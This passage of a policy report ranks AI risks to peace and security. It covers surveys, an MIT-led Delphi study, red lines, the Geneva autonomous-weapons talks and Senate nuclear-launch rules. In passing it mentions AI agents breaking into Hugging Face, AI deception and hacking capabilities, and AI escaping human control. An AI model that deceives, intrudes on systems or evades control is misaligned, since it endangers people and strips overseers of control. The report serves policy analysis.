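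This position does not depend on forecasts, so its supporters would have no reason to abandon it if LEAP's experts doubled their estimates. Its weakness is that the damage autonomous weapons have done so far may be a poor guide to what they will do once they are cheap and common. A respondent quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared autonomous weapons that target people to weapons of mass destruction. If that comparison is right, the drones in the example could kill far more than 10,000 people, and present military uses would rank highly even by expected deaths.

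Others put loss of control first. In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. In August 2026 more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

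The argument for this view is that the harm could be large-scale and irreversible, since people who cannot regain control of an AI cannot learn from the mistake. The letter's signatories know the technology well, but people who have chosen to build powerful AI may be inclined to overestimate its power. A slowdown that rivals could verify would also weaken the motive for preventive war, because neither side would expect the other to pull ahead. Without verification, a slowdown might make each side more afraid of falling behind.

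Many American security practitioners give priority to misuse by people. When IST's respondents chose the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next with 51%. Only 39% included people gradually ceding decisions to AI, even though the median respondent gave AI a 33% chance of operating outside human control within ten years. The ranking makes sense if respondents think most losses of control would do limited damage, whereas hostile states and terrorists already exist and intend harm. But every respondent saw the options in the same order, which may have made some more likely to be chosen.

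The Future of Life Institute treats the dangers as connected and campaigns against both superintelligence and autonomous weapons. Supporters can argue that haste, competition and poor testing make all these dangers worse, so governments should deal with those causes. Some of IST's respondents made a related point when they urged officials to see AI as an environment in which states compete, not just a tool to buy. The approach works well for testing and for reporting accidents. It is less helpful to a foreign ministry with only one team of negotiators, because a treaty on drones would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

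### The MIT-led ranking of 24 risks

The most systematic attempt to rank AI risks is a Delphi study, in which the same experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports three rounds held in late 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They rated the likelihood and severity of harm from 24 risks, and judged who was most vulnerable and who was most responsible for acting.

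The experts expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from these five risks:

- dangerous capabilities, such as deception and hacking
- competitive dynamics, meaning pressure to develop and deploy AI before it is safe
- weapons and cyberattacks, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons
- centralisation of power
- false information

A terrorist could use an AI's hacking skill, and so could an AI acting on its own, so the top-ranked risk does not settle whether misuse or loss of control should come first. The high ranking of competitive dynamics gives more support to addressing common causes, since a race does harm mainly by making other dangers more likely. None of the five risks is the outbreak of a war, although several could contribute to one.

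Unlike most such surveys, this one includes some evidence on how much the risks can be reduced. The experts' estimate for dangerous capabilities falls by 9.5 points when organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. For someone setting a budget, that fall is more useful than the estimate itself, because it is the part of the risk that the experts think money can remove.

The experts also judged AI users and others affected by AI to be the most vulnerable to its risks, but not the best placed to reduce them. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to the bodies that govern it. Military AI is an extreme case, since a family living next to a missile base cannot inspect the software that chooses targets.

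Looking only five years ahead favours dangers that are already visible. Experts in a Delphi study can also agree partly because they move towards the group's view, so the ranking is better evidence of what these experts could agree on than of which risk is greatest.

### How much risk people would accept

IST's survey also asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The foreword describes a similar decision from 1942, when the physicist Arthur Compton had to judge the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead.

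Thirty-five percent set the limit below 1%, while 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. For a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, a 1% limit means accepting up to 100,000 expected deaths, and a 20% limit up to 2 million.

Fifty-six people gave definite answers about both the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 and the highest probability they would accept. Of these, 61% put the risk at or above their limit: 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and 16% chose the same range for both. The ranges were wide, so a person who chose "1% to under 5%" twice might think the risk is 1.5% and accept 4%.

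The 61% who held this view were 34 of 56 people, or 31% of the 111 who completed the survey, although the foreword describes them as a majority of respondents. The rest either put the risk below their limit or did not give definite answers to both questions. There was also no general demand for caution across the survey, as 32% leaned towards safety over speed in AI development, 29% towards speed, and 38% wanted a balance.

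### Red lines

A red line is a use of AI that people want to rule out whatever its benefits. It has a practical advantage over a limit on risk, because people don't have to agree on a probability. An official who puts the chance of an AI launching nuclear weapons at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10% can both support a ban that has few drawbacks for their country. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that deciding which actions to forbid may be more urgent than deciding how much risk to accept.

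| Proposed red line | Respondents who supported it |
|---|---|
| People must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control nuclear command and control by itself | 89% |
| AI must not start military actions that could escalate between states | 70% |
| AI must not carry out cyber operations by itself | 67% |
| AI must not kill without human authorisation | 56% |
| AI must not be part of mass surveillance | 52% |

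Support is highest for banning things no government is known to do, and lower for banning things some armed forces already do or want to do. A ban on AI nuclear launches wouldn't stop the Pentagon from doing anything it does today, but a ban on killing without human authorisation could rule out drones it hopes to buy. Respondents picked the red lines they would propose from a list, so those who left one out may not oppose it.

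### The Geneva conference and the UN votes

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

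The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an agreement, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The presiding Swiss ambassador called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC said it regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complaining that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

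Votes at the UN General Assembly show how much the consensus rule matters. The ICRC reported that 164 states supported a 2023 Austrian resolution on the need to address autonomous weapons. But such a resolution is not binding, and states find it easier to agree that a problem is urgent than to accept limits on their own armies. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

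Those states could write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would leave out the countries most likely to fight a major war with such weapons.

Even a strong treaty might not cover the case that matters most for starting a war, such as an uncrewed submarine torpedoing a rival's uncrewed submarine. The UN and the ICRC want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the operator cannot predict, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The submarine targets a machine, so negotiators would have to show that its effects were unpredictable or write separate rules on where such weapons may operate. In *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, Travers (2026) asked before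 the conference whether the talks could meet the broader challenges of algorithmic warfare. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover software that only recommends targets.

### The Senate's nuclear-launch language

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting too. The bill would therefore leave the launch decision to the president but would not stop AI from choosing the targets in the plan the president considers.

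The rest of the draft deals with autonomous weapons and encourages the Pentagon to use more of them. It would require each system to let operators supervise it and take manual control, and to record how it selected targets. A central register would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's provision to keep people in authority over lethal force.

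The register could be one of the most useful parts of the draft, because researchers now have no count of how often military AI goes wrong and how often people catch it. But the draft relies on a Pentagon office for testing, and the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text based on its own June draft and a version that the House had passed in July, so Congress may not vote on the June wording. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong limits.

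The Pentagon states in its January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a passage quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The strategy's supporters could defend this ranking by arguing that a rival with better AI is the greater danger. But it is hard to reconcile with the views of IST's respondents, who worried most that military AI would speed up decisions beyond commanders' control.

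### AI companies' limits and the remaining gaps

AI companies can restrict what customers do with their models. Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons led to its dispute with the Pentagon. Within a few months, Gillibrand, Senator Elissa Slotkin and a bipartisan group in the House introduced bills to make similar restrictions law. A law would bind every supplier and would still apply if one company could no longer insist on its terms.

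| Measure | Route to war it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A binding treaty on autonomous weapons, if the Geneva talks produce one | A machine takes a military action nobody ordered | Countries that stay out, and software that only advises |
| The Senate committee's ban on AI nuclear-launch decisions | A machine takes a military action nobody ordered, but only with nuclear weapons | False warnings and bad advice that persuade a president to launch |
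| The committee's rules on supervision, manual control and records | A machine takes a military action nobody ordered | Other countries' weapons, and AI agents in company laboratories |
| Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons | A machine takes a military action nobody ordered | Other companies' models, and Claude's use in intelligence and planning |
| The proposed prohibition on superintelligence | An AI outside human control uses force | AI that already exists, and countries that ignore the ban |

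Governments and companies have concentrated on machines that act without orders, understandably, since rules can cover specific weapons and inspectors can examine them. They have given much less attention to misleading advice from AI. Half of the 42 IST respondents who answered questions on nuclear weapons were concerned about adding AI to nuclear command and control, and 21% were positive. At a forum in New York in November, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that AI could leave leaders less time to think and to defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). He spoke ahead of a conference on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

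A useful rule on advice from software would be less dramatic than a ban. For example, a government could write the European Leadership Network's minimum conditions for human control into law and require an officer to check any warning of attack against a source the software did not use. The Senate committee's launch ban does not require either of these measures.

Of the measures in the table, only the prohibition on superintelligence would do much to stop leaders from choosing war because they trust their own AI or fear a rival's. Agreements that let rivals check each other's progress could reduce that fear. Sixty-one percent of IST's respondents thought the United States should pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. But they rated testing the most effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe and international coordination the least effective. A country can test its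 own models without anyone's consent, but that does nothing to reassure a rival that can't see the results.
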